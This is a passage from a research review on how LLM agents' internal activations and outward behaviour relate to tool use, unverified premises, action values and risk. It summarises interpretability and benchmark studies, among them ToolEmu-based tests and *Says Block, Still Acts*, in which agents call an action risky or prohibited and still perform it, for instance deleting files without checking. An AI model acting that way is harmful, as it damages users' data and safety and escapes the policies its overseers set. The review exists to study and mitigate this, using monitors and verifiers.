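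Both studies found that a linear probe predicts a model's need for a tool better than the model's own statements do, and that the model's calls don't follow that need closely. But Sun and colleagues found that models overuse tools by default, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that three of their four models mostly underused the calculator. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, which made 3,708 calls on 2,250 tasks in the first study and 754 calls on 4,000 sums in the second. The model's knowledge of its own limits can hardly explain such a difference, so the prompts and tools must matter a great deal. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible explanation: the long prompt around an agent creates a default tendency to call tools, which the content of the request then suppresses.

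### Known and unknown facts

Activations also carry information about whether a model has encountered something before. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Brzezinka of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In that study, simple measures of how spread out the activations were at the last token of a question separated well-known Polish people and places from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can predict whether a name occurred in a model's training data, and do so better in larger models.

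Familiarity is a poor guide to correctness, however. In the Polish models, the same signal was a much weaker predictor of whether the answer would be right, because a politician may appear thousands of times in the training data without the model learning her year of birth. The problem is worse for an agent working with a company's database, since a table name like "customers" is very familiar even though the model has never seen that company's table.

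In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), adding a direction associated with unknown entities to the model's activations raised the number of questions the model declined to answer from 132 to 316 out of 400. This shows that adding a large amount of the direction can cause the model to decline, but not that the direction explains the 132 cases where it declined without the intervention.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines what a model's ordinary abstentions depend on. A probe for whether the model's answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers removed the part of the probe's signal that the model's confidence explained, the rest predicted abstention at chance level (0.51). The model's abstentions therefore seem to follow its confidence, with no separate information about correctness. If so, abstention would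 not protect an agent from its confident errors, which are the most dangerous.

Some of the information in activations is also available from simpler measures. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried to identify questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct. A probe did better than the entropy of the first output token (a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible first tokens) in Llama and Gemma, but no better in Qwen, where the AUROCs were 0.877 and 0.879. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding a correctness probe did not measurably improve a baseline that included question features and the agreement among several sampled answers.

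### Needing a tool and needing to verify a premise

None of this yet concerns the facts an agent takes for granted when it acts, such as that the folder exists, the backup is current, or the account is the right one. An agent can need a tool to answer a question without needing to verify such a premise, and vice versa.

| Step | Does the model need a tool? | Does it depend on an unverified premise? |
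|---|---|---|
| Multiply 867 by 671 | Depends on the model | No |
| Write to a customer that her records are gone | No | Yes, if nobody confirmed the deletion |
| Delete old records after checking the copy, the backup and the permission | Yes | No |
| Delete them without checking | Yes | Yes |

A perfect probe for tool necessity would produce the same output for both deletions, because no model can delete records without the database tool. It would also fail to flag the letter, because writing it requires no tool.

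The labelling method doesn't carry over either. Suppose the agent's log contains only the word "staging", and a researcher asks the model ten times which copy of the database it is on. The model answers "test" every time. The rule used by Cheng and colleagues labels a check unnecessary if the database really is a test copy, and necessary if it is live. But the log is identical in both cases, so no probe could separate them. A sum doesn't have this problem because its answer follows from the question. For a premise, the label should record whether the log settles it and whether the best action depends on it, regardless of whether the model's guess is right.

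*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models withdraw planned actions when circumstances change, distinguishes three kinds of premise: facts that must be warranted, permissions that must be in force, and obstacles that must be absent. When an agent drops a premise, it should also drop any premise derived from it. For example, if it inferred from a schedule that a backup exists, and the schedule turns out to be old, it should stop relying on both the schedule and the backup. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates uncertainty that only the user can resolve from uncertainty that a lookup can resolve. The employee has to say which records she meant, but the agent can run a query to find out which server it is on.

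Listing the premises is also difficult. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) computes which remembered facts an agent should verify before an action, given the cost of each check, but acknowledges that even an exact solution does not guarantee a complete list of premises. An agent that never considered a cascade rule, for example, can't decide to check it.

### Only proxies so far

No one appears to have published a probe for whether an agent is relying on a premise it hasn't verified. Researchers have tested this only through proxies, some closer than others.

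One proxy is a question that assumes something false, such as "Why does the moon only come out at night?" *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 naturally occurring questions of this type and 500 ordinary ones. Probes on the activations of five models detected the false assumptions with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, while measures of the models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking a model whether the premise was valid didn't help much, as Qwen2.5-7B gave ordinary questions an average validity score of 0.93 and those with false assumptions 0.84. The activations therefore contain information that the confidence measures miss, though an AUROC of about 0.7 is a weak signal for deciding when to interrupt an agent. The premises also concern general knowledge, which the models could have learned in training.

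Another proxy is whether a supplied text contains the answer to a question. Luo (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, subtracted the average activation for texts without the answer from the average for texts with it, and used the difference as a direction for deciding whether to answer or abstain. For Qwen2.5-7B, these decisions were 83% accurate on the datasets used to find the direction, and less than three points worse on average when the direction came from a different dataset. Trained classifiers lost 16 and 22 points in the same transfer. This proxy is closer to an agent's situation because the context lacks the needed information. But the model is given a question that specifies the fact to look for, whereas an agent has to notice for itself that its command depends on the state of a backup.

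*FinInteract* (2026) covers uncertainty about what the user means. It found that ambiguity in financial questions is linearly readable in four open models, mostly towards the last layers. However, being able to ask for clarification made the open models and GPT-4o answer worse, and only GPT-5 benefited.

The most closely related study is *Claim Laundering* (2026), which examines cases where an agent's record lists an action as successful but the environment shows that it failed. On phone tasks, the open models' own scores barely distinguished true success claims from false ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61). Across all phone states, with and without such claims, probes on the hidden states detected failure with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a text-only classifier. The activations thus retained evidence of failure that was not reflected in the models' output, which followed the record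 instead.

In those cases, though, the evidence against the claim was on the screen. When nobody has verified a premise, the log may contain nothing that contradicts it. The network would then have to represent that no check took place, which is probably harder to encode than a contradiction. In a behavioural test with 43 cases per model, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents held back more when the requester said something that conflicted with the action than when the supporting evidence was absent.

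Tools can also hide that information is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that the payment company Stripe and the code host GitHub report whether a list has more entries. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field for marking a tool result as partial. If an agent receives the first 100 of 300 linked invoices through the protocol, its log may contain no sign that the other 200 exist.

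## Whether encoded information drives the agent's choice

A probe that detected a missing backup could serve as an alarm even if the agent's network never used the information. Predicting or changing what the agent does is harder, because a probe can score highly even if the network ignores the fact, or if the probe itself computes the fact from simpler information in the activations.

Networks encode information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined networks trained on a task that didn't depend on a certain property of the input. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, even when it varied at random. Researchers usually keep probes linear, as Belinkov's overview *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes, so that the probes can compute very little themselves. But a linear probe on several thousand dimensions can still memorize a small dataset,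 so researchers need other controls.

### What the standard controls rule out

A control task tests whether a probe has memorized its labels, as the reassigned labels did in the study of forks and microwaves. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, trained a second probe of the same kind on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the original probe's. They called the difference selectivity. If a probe for "live database" scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random labels attached to database names, most of its score could come from memorizing names.

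In an agent's log, deletions tend to come late in a task, so a probe might detect only the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in the reasoning. Its probes beat probes trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they detected more than position.

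Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random labels, within 20 points of its score on real labels, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. It may have scored this high on random labels simply because the activations made each word easy to identify.

Simple baselines, like the word counts in the lock-tracking study, test whether the answer can be found without the network's computation. Neither kind of control shows whether the network uses the information.

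One way to test whether an agent uses encoded information is to remove the information from its activations and see whether its choice changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a property from a model's activations, measured the change in its predictions, and found that a high probe score did not mean the model relied on the property. Erasure can damage other information, so researchers compare its effect with that of removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that an older erasure method failed this comparison in two of three cases, while two more precise methods passed. If the choice doesn't change, the test is still inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information in another layer or in a form that the method doesn't remove.

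Steering adds information by pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction. If this push changes the agent's choice and a random push of the same size does not, the choice responds to that direction in particular. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board were evidence of this kind.

### Action values in a maze and a web shop

Luo and colleagues used probes and steering to study action value in three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their first environment is a 5×5 grid where the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and has 24 steps to reach the goal. Every prompt lists all the cells revealed so far. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 13% of maps, and 81% of its attempts contained a loop in which it alternated between two actions. The other two models succeeded on 55% and 58%.

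The loops don't seem to come from the agent losing track of the map. A linear probe that labelled each cell as free, blocked or unrevealed recovered the entire map without error in 72% to 80% of states. The prompt states the same facts, but the result shows that the network encoded them in a form the probe could read.

The value of a move is more interesting because the prompt doesn't state it. The researchers defined it as

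V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g),

where sₐ is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path on the map revealed so far, counting unrevealed cells as free. In one of their printed episodes, an agent at [1,0] with a goal at [1,4] moves up to [1,1] and learns that [1,2] is blocked. Its options are now:

| Move | Leads to | Shortest known path from there | Distance ignoring obstacles |
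|---|---|---|---|
| Up | [1,2] | Blocked | 2 |
| Right | [2,1] | 4 | 4 |
| Left | [0,1] | 4 | 4 |
| Down | [1,0] | 6 | 4 |

The model in this episode correctly moved right. If it had moved down instead, the move would have revealed nothing new at [1,0]. After moving back up, the model would have received exactly the same prompt as before, because the printed prompts list explored cells but not earlier moves. An agent that always takes its most likely action would then repeat these two moves until it ran out of steps, so one bad preference at one cell can make the whole episode fail.

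When an obstacle forces a detour, a baseline that ignores obstacles can't distinguish down from left and right. The probe, which read the last token of the prompt, did well in these cases. Another probe predicted the distance to the goal from every cell on the map, including cells where a known obstacle forces a detour.

The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated store where the agent searches, clicks and buys, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the instruction. WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so Luo and colleagues estimated them. At pages where the model did not strongly favor one product, they took its preferred click and up to two alternatives, ran 40 continuations from each with the same model, and averaged the final rewards. The probe was used to predict which of two products had the higher average from the activations at their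 identifiers in the prompt. The baseline ranked products by how closely their text matched the instruction.

This value depends on the model's later mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B completed a purchase in only about half of its episodes, so a "better" click may just be one after which it completes a purchase.

### Value-policy dissociation

The table compares the probe's ranking with the model's most likely action:

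| | Both right | Probe right, model wrong | Probe wrong, model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

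Luo and colleagues call the gap value-policy dissociation. The contrast between the two middle columns is less informative than it looks, because their difference always equals the probe's accuracy minus the model's. Like the tool-necessity probes, this one also had the advantage of training on the researchers' labels.

The WebShop rows contain better evidence. If a model's choices depended on the value signal, it should choose better when the signal is correct. But Qwen2.5-32B chose the better product in 50% of the cases that the probe got right and 48% of those it got wrong. The figures were 48% and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 52% and 72% for GPT-OSS. The decisions were close by design, so the models may use the signal more when one product is clearly better.

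The study reports no control task and no erasure test. Its baselines are untrained rules, while the probe was trained on labelled examples. A classifier trained on the printed list of cells, or on the product descriptions, would be a fairer baseline for testing whether the network or the probe computed the values.

The Qwen models also had to answer without a chain of thought. Reasoning may help a model use information it already has. Okcu and colleagues found that in their own grid maze, GPT-OSS-20B's average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though probes then located the agent less precisely.

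### Why pushing along the probe's direction did little

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on the decoded values. They edited the activations at various strengths and measured how much the models' preferences shifted towards the action the probe favoured. Edits along the probe's direction had little effect when scaled to the intended change in value. Larger edits worked only at some layers.

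*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* offers an explanation. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. Suppose one component of the activations rises when an action is good but also fluctuates for irrelevant reasons, and a second component shares most of those fluctuations but doesn't depend on whether the action is good. If both have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the best probe gives them weights of 1 and −0.9, because subtracting the second cancels most of the noise. But when an action is better, only the first component changes. Steering along the probe raises the first and lowers the second, a combination the network rarely produces, so later layers may not respond to it. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering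 directions were closer to Δμ than the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Natural Value Transport (NVT), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, starts from changes that occur naturally. In the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. For each pair they recorded the change in the four decoded distances, Δv, and the change in the hidden state, Δh. They then found the matrix B that minimizes

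Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where the weights wᵢ balance the comparisons and λ discourages large entries. To favour one move over another, they multiplied B by the desired change in distances and added the result to the hidden state. In WebShop, Δv is a single number, the difference in average reward between two products, and the solution is

B = Σ wᵢΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σ wᵢΔvᵢ² + λ).

This is essentially a weighted average of the differences between better and worse products, which makes it a close relative of Δμ.

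NVT shifted preferences more consistently than the probe direction, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, nor did versions with scrambled training pairs or coordinates. The effect therefore depends on the specific direction, but that direction may encode more than value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the obstacle information as well as the distances, and can change the move the model selects. By the later layers, Δh probably includes some information about the new move. NVT could then work by pushing the model directly towards a move, which would not show that the model normally uses the values to choose.

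### The closed loop

In the last experiment, the probe chose an action at each step and NVT pushed the model towards it.

| | Episodes | Unsteered | Steered | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% | 30% | 24% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% | 17% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% | 37% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42% |
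| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55% |

Every result improved, though a gain of six or nine mazes out of 100 is small. These runs had no random-edit control. That matters most in the grid, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps making the same choice from the same prompt, so almost any disturbance might free it.

Luo and colleagues wanted to study the model's own choice, so they did not have the software carry out the action that the probe ranked highest. The software could do that if the only aim were a better agent.

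### Safety judgments and actions

The results cover three open models in two small environments, and the experiments define an action's value by success at the task. For the database agent, deleting the old records has a high task value whether or not a backup exists. A controller that steered the agent towards actions with high task value might well make it more dangerous.

The closest counterpart on safety is *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models on workplace scenarios where the software would carry out an action that a stated policy prohibited. The models sometimes judged correctly that the action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing a tool call. A probe trained on activations during judgment also worked while the models were choosing an action, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 at each model's best layer.

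Edits that pushed the judgment towards "block" had only 1% to 3.6% as much effect on the action as edits designed to change the action. This comparison favors the action edits, because the researchers derived them from whatever most affected the action. In a second, more convincing test, the model's text stated the judgment "BLOCK" before the model chose an action. Pushing the model's activations further towards "block" just before that word affected the later choice no more than a random push did. In one model, however, changing the written judgment itself strongly shifted the choice.

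Okcu and colleagues also found that editing the text changed the model's choice more than editing its activations. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct switched it to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. They caution that the failed activation edits don't show that the information is unused, because they edited only the last 12 tokens of reasoning and the model could still draw on the earlier text.

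In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) used probes to separate safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. But a probe's accuracy on an attention head (one of the network's small components) had almost no correlation with how much removing that head changed the model's preference for safe code. For cross-site scripting, a common web vulnerability, steering the heads with the best probes reduced the rate of vulnerable code from 55% to 53%. Steering the heads with the largest causal effects reduced it to 18%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 90% to 78%. These are best-case figures because Yan and Yao chose the settings on the test questions.

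When steering doesn't change a model's choices, researchers need to check that the edit can affect anything at all. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B from which they could read whether a gambler's gains or losses were final or only on paper. Steering along that direction didn't reliably change the model's risk-taking. But it also barely changed the model's answers when they asked directly whether the outcome was final, so the edit may have been ineffective.

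### What an equivalent test for risk would need

A test for risk could extend the pairs of logs suggested earlier, which differ only in whether the last backup succeeded. The instruction, the available commands and the task reward would have to be the same in both logs. The test would also need control edits, like Jiao and Anderson's edit to a tool that the agent never called. For the database agent, the edits could include:

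| Edit to the log | Effect on the danger of deleting |
|---|---|
| The customer database's last backup failed instead of succeeding | Greater |
| An unrelated payroll database's last backup failed instead of succeeding | None |
| The customer database's last backup failed, but a later line reports a verified manual copy | None |

The third edit would catch a probe that only detects the word "failed". Other pairs should require the model to combine two lines, as with the environment variable that overrides a configuration file.

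Researchers could measure harm by running each command on disposable copies of the system and recording what nobody can restore. They would have to score harm separately from task success and base the score only on what the log supports. If the log doesn't mention a backup, the score should be an average over systems with and without one. The agent also needs a safe alternative, such as a read-only query about the backup, so that it can avoid harm without failing the task.

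The probe would have to work on kinds of harm absent from its training data and beat both a text classifier and a control for step number. Researchers could test whether the agent uses the information by transplanting activations between the two logs in a pair. If activations from the log with the failed backup make the agent stop in the other log, its choice depends on something in them. NVT-style edits fitted to the same pairs could help narrow down what that is. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) has a sensible rule for steering, which is to subtract the effect of a random direction applied at the same strength and treat the result as inconclusive if the random direction alone pushes the behaviour to its limit.

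Researchers should measure the outcome by the commands the agent runs in a sandbox. They should count safe deletions as well as harmful ones, because otherwise an edit that stops the agent from deleting anything would look like a success.

As with the belief-action gap, an agent that encodes the harm and deletes anyway may just give the harm little weight. Prompts that describe the data loss as more or less serious would help test this. If the agent stops deleting once the prompt says that the records are irreplaceable, it can use the information about the backup, and the problem is that it gives the loss little weight by default.

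## Behavioural tests: what agents can say about their environment and its risks, and what they do

Researchers can test an agent without access to its activations by asking it about its environment and the risks there, and comparing its answers with the facts and with what it does. These tests cover stronger models than most of the probing studies do, but an answer is only indirect evidence of what the activations contain.

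### A quiz after the tasks

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Task2Quiz, in which an agent carries out tasks in a text adventure game and then answers questions about the place it explored. The games run on TextWorld, a framework that stores every fact about a game as a symbolic statement, so software can write the questions and grade the answers without human labels.

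The 30 games have between three and 20 rooms. The software locks 40% of the doors or containers and adds useless keys. To make the agent see as much of the game as possible, the software drafts a task for every reachable room and object, then repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new places and objects. This produced 224 tasks.

Fixed rules then turn the stored facts into 1,967 questions. For example, the fact in(apple, kitchen) becomes "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" Other questions cover which rooms connect, the direction from one place to another, which key fits which lock, and properties such as whether a box is locked. Each question has a prerequisite, such as having reached the kitchen. If the agent never met the prerequisite, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable", so agents get credit for recognizing what they haven't found out.

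These are the results for agents that kept their full history in the prompt:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score | Location questions | Property questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the model that completed the fewest had the highest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

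The scoring explains part of this, because an agent that explores little faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable" and earns credit by saying so. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that agents often score this way on direction and connectivity questions. Qwen3-32B also gets much of its lead from these questions. It scored 69.9% on connectivity, against 51.7% for GPT-5.1, while their location scores were nearly equal. The quiz mostly measures whether an agent's answers fit what it has seen, and is a weaker measure of how much the agent has learned about the game.

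Agents did worst on questions about properties, such as whether a box is locked, which they can't tell until they try to open it. They scored poorly whether or not they had the evidence, so they often gave a definite answer about something they had never tested. An agent that assumes a backup exists without checking makes a similar mistake.

Liu and colleagues also tried three memory modules, which store extracts from the history and retrieve them later. All three lowered task success for every model tested, by 7 to 22 percentage points, and seven of the nine combinations of module and model lowered the quiz score too. The two exceptions both used the A-MEM module, which raised the quiz scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B by less than two points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the modules discard details while summarizing. The tasks were also short, with reference solutions averaging four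 to six actions, so the full history probably fitted in the prompt and a memory module had little to add. The result may not hold for agents that work for days and have to compress their logs.

### Maps from self-directed exploration

Liu and colleagues think agents' main problem is exploring too little rather than forgetting what they find. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more cleanly. The models' only task was to build an accurate map of three connected rooms containing 12 objects. In the active condition, a model chose where to go and look, for up to 20 steps, and decided when to stop. In the passive condition, it read the log of a scripted explorer. The model then answered questions such as which direction one object lies from another. The table gives the average scores for the text and image versions of the test.

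| Model | Text, scripted log | Text, own exploration | Images, scripted log | Images, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 72.0% | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 81.5% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6% | 65.9% | 43.1% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the best at interpreting a good text log but much worse at collecting one. It tended to go through each new door before it had finished exploring the current room, and it often stopped while some positions were still uncertain. When given the log from a simpler script that just looks around at each location, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% in the text version, 12 points more than with its own exploration. The script needed about nine steps, while GPT-5.2 took 11 on average. An agent like this might correctly infer from a full log that a database is live, but never run the query that would put the evidence there.

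The researchers also had the model write out its current map as structured data at each step. In the text version, the final maps of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about 80% correct. In about a third of checks, the written position of an object the model had already seen became less accurate from one step to the next, even though nothing had moved. The models also had to identify which of a set of marked points they had not yet observed. In text, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 64.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 79.2%, so even strong models have an imperfect record of what they haven't checked.

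In another test, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the model back to find the changes. In text, both models found nearly all of them, with F1 scores of about 98%. In images, GPT-5.2 still gave the old facing direction for 69% of the turned objects. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia, but poor vision may explain much of it. GPT-5.2's image-based maps had the right facing direction for only 20% of objects even when nothing had changed, so it may have kept the old answer because it couldn't make out the new one. The text result is encouraging and more relevant to an agent that works on servers, but these models were told to look for changes, and a server agent usually isn't.

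### State tracking under load

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied what happens as an agent has more to keep track of. In the main environment, the agent moves items between rooms, containers and slots in a required order. State size is the number of rooms, containers and items to track, and state dependency is the number of conditions that link each sub-goal to the current state. The agent keeps a written world model. The language model reads it and chooses an action in one call, then updates it in a second call after the result comes back.

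Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at a state size of 5 and never at 20 or more. In a finer scan at the lowest level of dependency, its performance dropped near 14. The drop came at about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that stronger models reach the limit later, since GPT-4o-mini is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o but its drop came later.

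The steep drop is weak evidence that the agent has a fixed capacity for tracking state. Song and Cai compare the drop to water boiling at a critical temperature, and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. But small errors can also produce a steep decline when a task has many steps. If all 40 steps have to go right, the agent succeeds 67% of the time when each step has a 0.99 probability of success, 13% of the time at 0.95, and 1.5% at 0.90. Song and Cai also chose their main environment because pilot runs had shown a drop of at least 20 points there, which further weakens the evidence.

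To find out whether the written state or the action failed first, Song and Cai compared the written state with the true one at every step. They dated the written state's failure to the first step at which its average agreement with the true state, over a short window, fell below one half, and the action's failure to the first invalid action. Near the drop, the written state failed first in 71% to 78% of collapsed runs, depending on the model and environment, with a median lead of two steps. The action failed first in at most 3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main environment, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action and 39% when it happened.

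A monitor that compared an agent's notes with the real system could give some warning. However, the planner chose its actions from the written state, so the design makes it likely that errors in the notes would come before invalid actions. The activations may also have contained better information than the notes. The measure counts an action as invalid only when its preconditions don't hold, so it would miss a valid command that deletes records from the wrong database.

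### Predicting what an action will do

An agent could avoid some damage if it could predict the result of a command before sending it. The simulators described in section 1 do this by writing the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two models trained to make these predictions on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. A language model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality.

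During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's factuality score improved the most of its five scores, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest throughout. This is roughly what we would expect, since it is easier to predict that a database will report how many rows it deleted than to predict the number.

The Qwen team also reports that training on this kind of prediction improved an agent's performance on seven benchmarks. That fits the idea that agents choose better when they can predict consequences. But the model also saw many logs of agents at work during this training, so the improvement doesn't show that the agent makes such predictions when it chooses an action.

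Deletions that print no output make it hard to test whether a model keeps track of files. In a Linux terminal, "rm -f report.txt" normally prints nothing, whether or not the file existed and whatever it contained. A model that predicts an empty reply is therefore scored as correct even if it has no record of any files. This failure shows only when a later command tries to read report.txt, so a test that scores one step at a time can miss it.

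The same problem affects training. In the reinforcement-learning stage, *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains the model to predict only one turn from each recorded session, so the model rarely has to predict the later turn that would reveal a silent change. For websites, phones and desktops, the developers removed turns in which the visible state didn't change, because such turns usually came from slow systems. That filter would also remove a click that deleted a record without changing the screen.

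Long and colleagues designed their simulator, Trace2Env, to address this problem. For each action, a model proposes an observation and a list of lasting changes to the state. Separate software checks the changes against rules drawn from past logs and, if they pass, stores them for later steps. For the deletion, the observation would be empty and the stored change would be that report.txt no longer exists. The simulator also labels each past record it retrieves as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format, so that a file from an old session doesn't reappear in a new one.

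The researchers also used a test that can catch changes the simulator forgets. An agent acts inside the simulation, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment to see whether they are still valid. The actions were valid more often with Trace2Env than with a simulator that works from a prompt alone. This suggests that a language model can track silent changes if software makes it write them down. But the replay tests used two text games, and Trace2Env can only learn effects that appear in its logs. If nobody ever looked for a customer's invoices after deleting the customer, the logs don't show that the invoices disappear too.

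### Risk: direct questions, transcripts and actions

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents avoid actions that they call dangerous when asked. The agents worked in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools so that no real damage can occur. ToolEmu has 311 tools and 144 test cases, which involve risks such as privacy breaches and financial loss. The researchers ran several agents on these cases and collected 934 transcripts. A language-model judge found risky actions in 524 of them, and the researchers kept 328 of those after removing near-duplicates and filtering the rest by hand.

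They made three tests from each transcript:

- In the knowledge test, the model reads a short abstract description and says whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk wants to free up space, and the agent deletes files without verifying their importance.
- In the identification test, the model reads the full transcript, with its tool calls and results, and says whether it is risky.
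- In the execution test, the model takes over as the agent just before the first risky action. A language-model judge rates the safety of what it does next from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

The last two columns of the table show the execution test with added safeguards.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with verifier and abstractor |
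|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (V3 in the last two columns) | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
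| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model scored above 98% on the knowledge test and below 26% on the execution test, where the average was 13.3%. The abstract reports a drop of more than 23% from knowledge to identification, but the figures for individual models give an average drop of 21 points, from 99.3% to 78.2%.

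A model can miss a risk even when the transcript it reads contains the facts needed to recognise it. In one transcript, a user asks an agent to turn on the north–south pedestrian crossing at an intersection. The agent checks the lights and learns that east–west traffic has a green light. It then sets the crossing to "walk", which sends pedestrians into the path of the cars. GPT-4o-mini read the transcript and answered that it was not risky.

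All 328 transcripts are risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would score 100% on the first two tests. This might be why Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 85% on identification while GPT-4 scored only 60%. Adding harmless transcripts would show whether the models can tell risky transcripts from harmless ones.

The execution figures probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. The test includes only scenarios where some agent had already acted riskily, and the judge fails an action for even a mild risk. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one, the user asks Claude 3 Opus to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. It finds two, "Test for Math Exam" and "Test Project Presentation", and deletes both. The study counts this as a failure because both tasks were in progress and the agent didn't check first. But the user had asked for exactly these deletions,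 so the agent could have recognized the loss and still reasonably concluded that it had permission.

### A verifier with an abstraction step

Since the models were better at judging risky actions than at avoiding them, Tang and colleagues added a second copy of the same model as a verifier. The verifier reads the history and the agent's proposed action before the software carries it out. If it finds a risk, it writes a critique and the agent proposes a different action. Another copy, the abstractor, first rewrites the transcript as a short general description, because the models had scored best on that kind of text.

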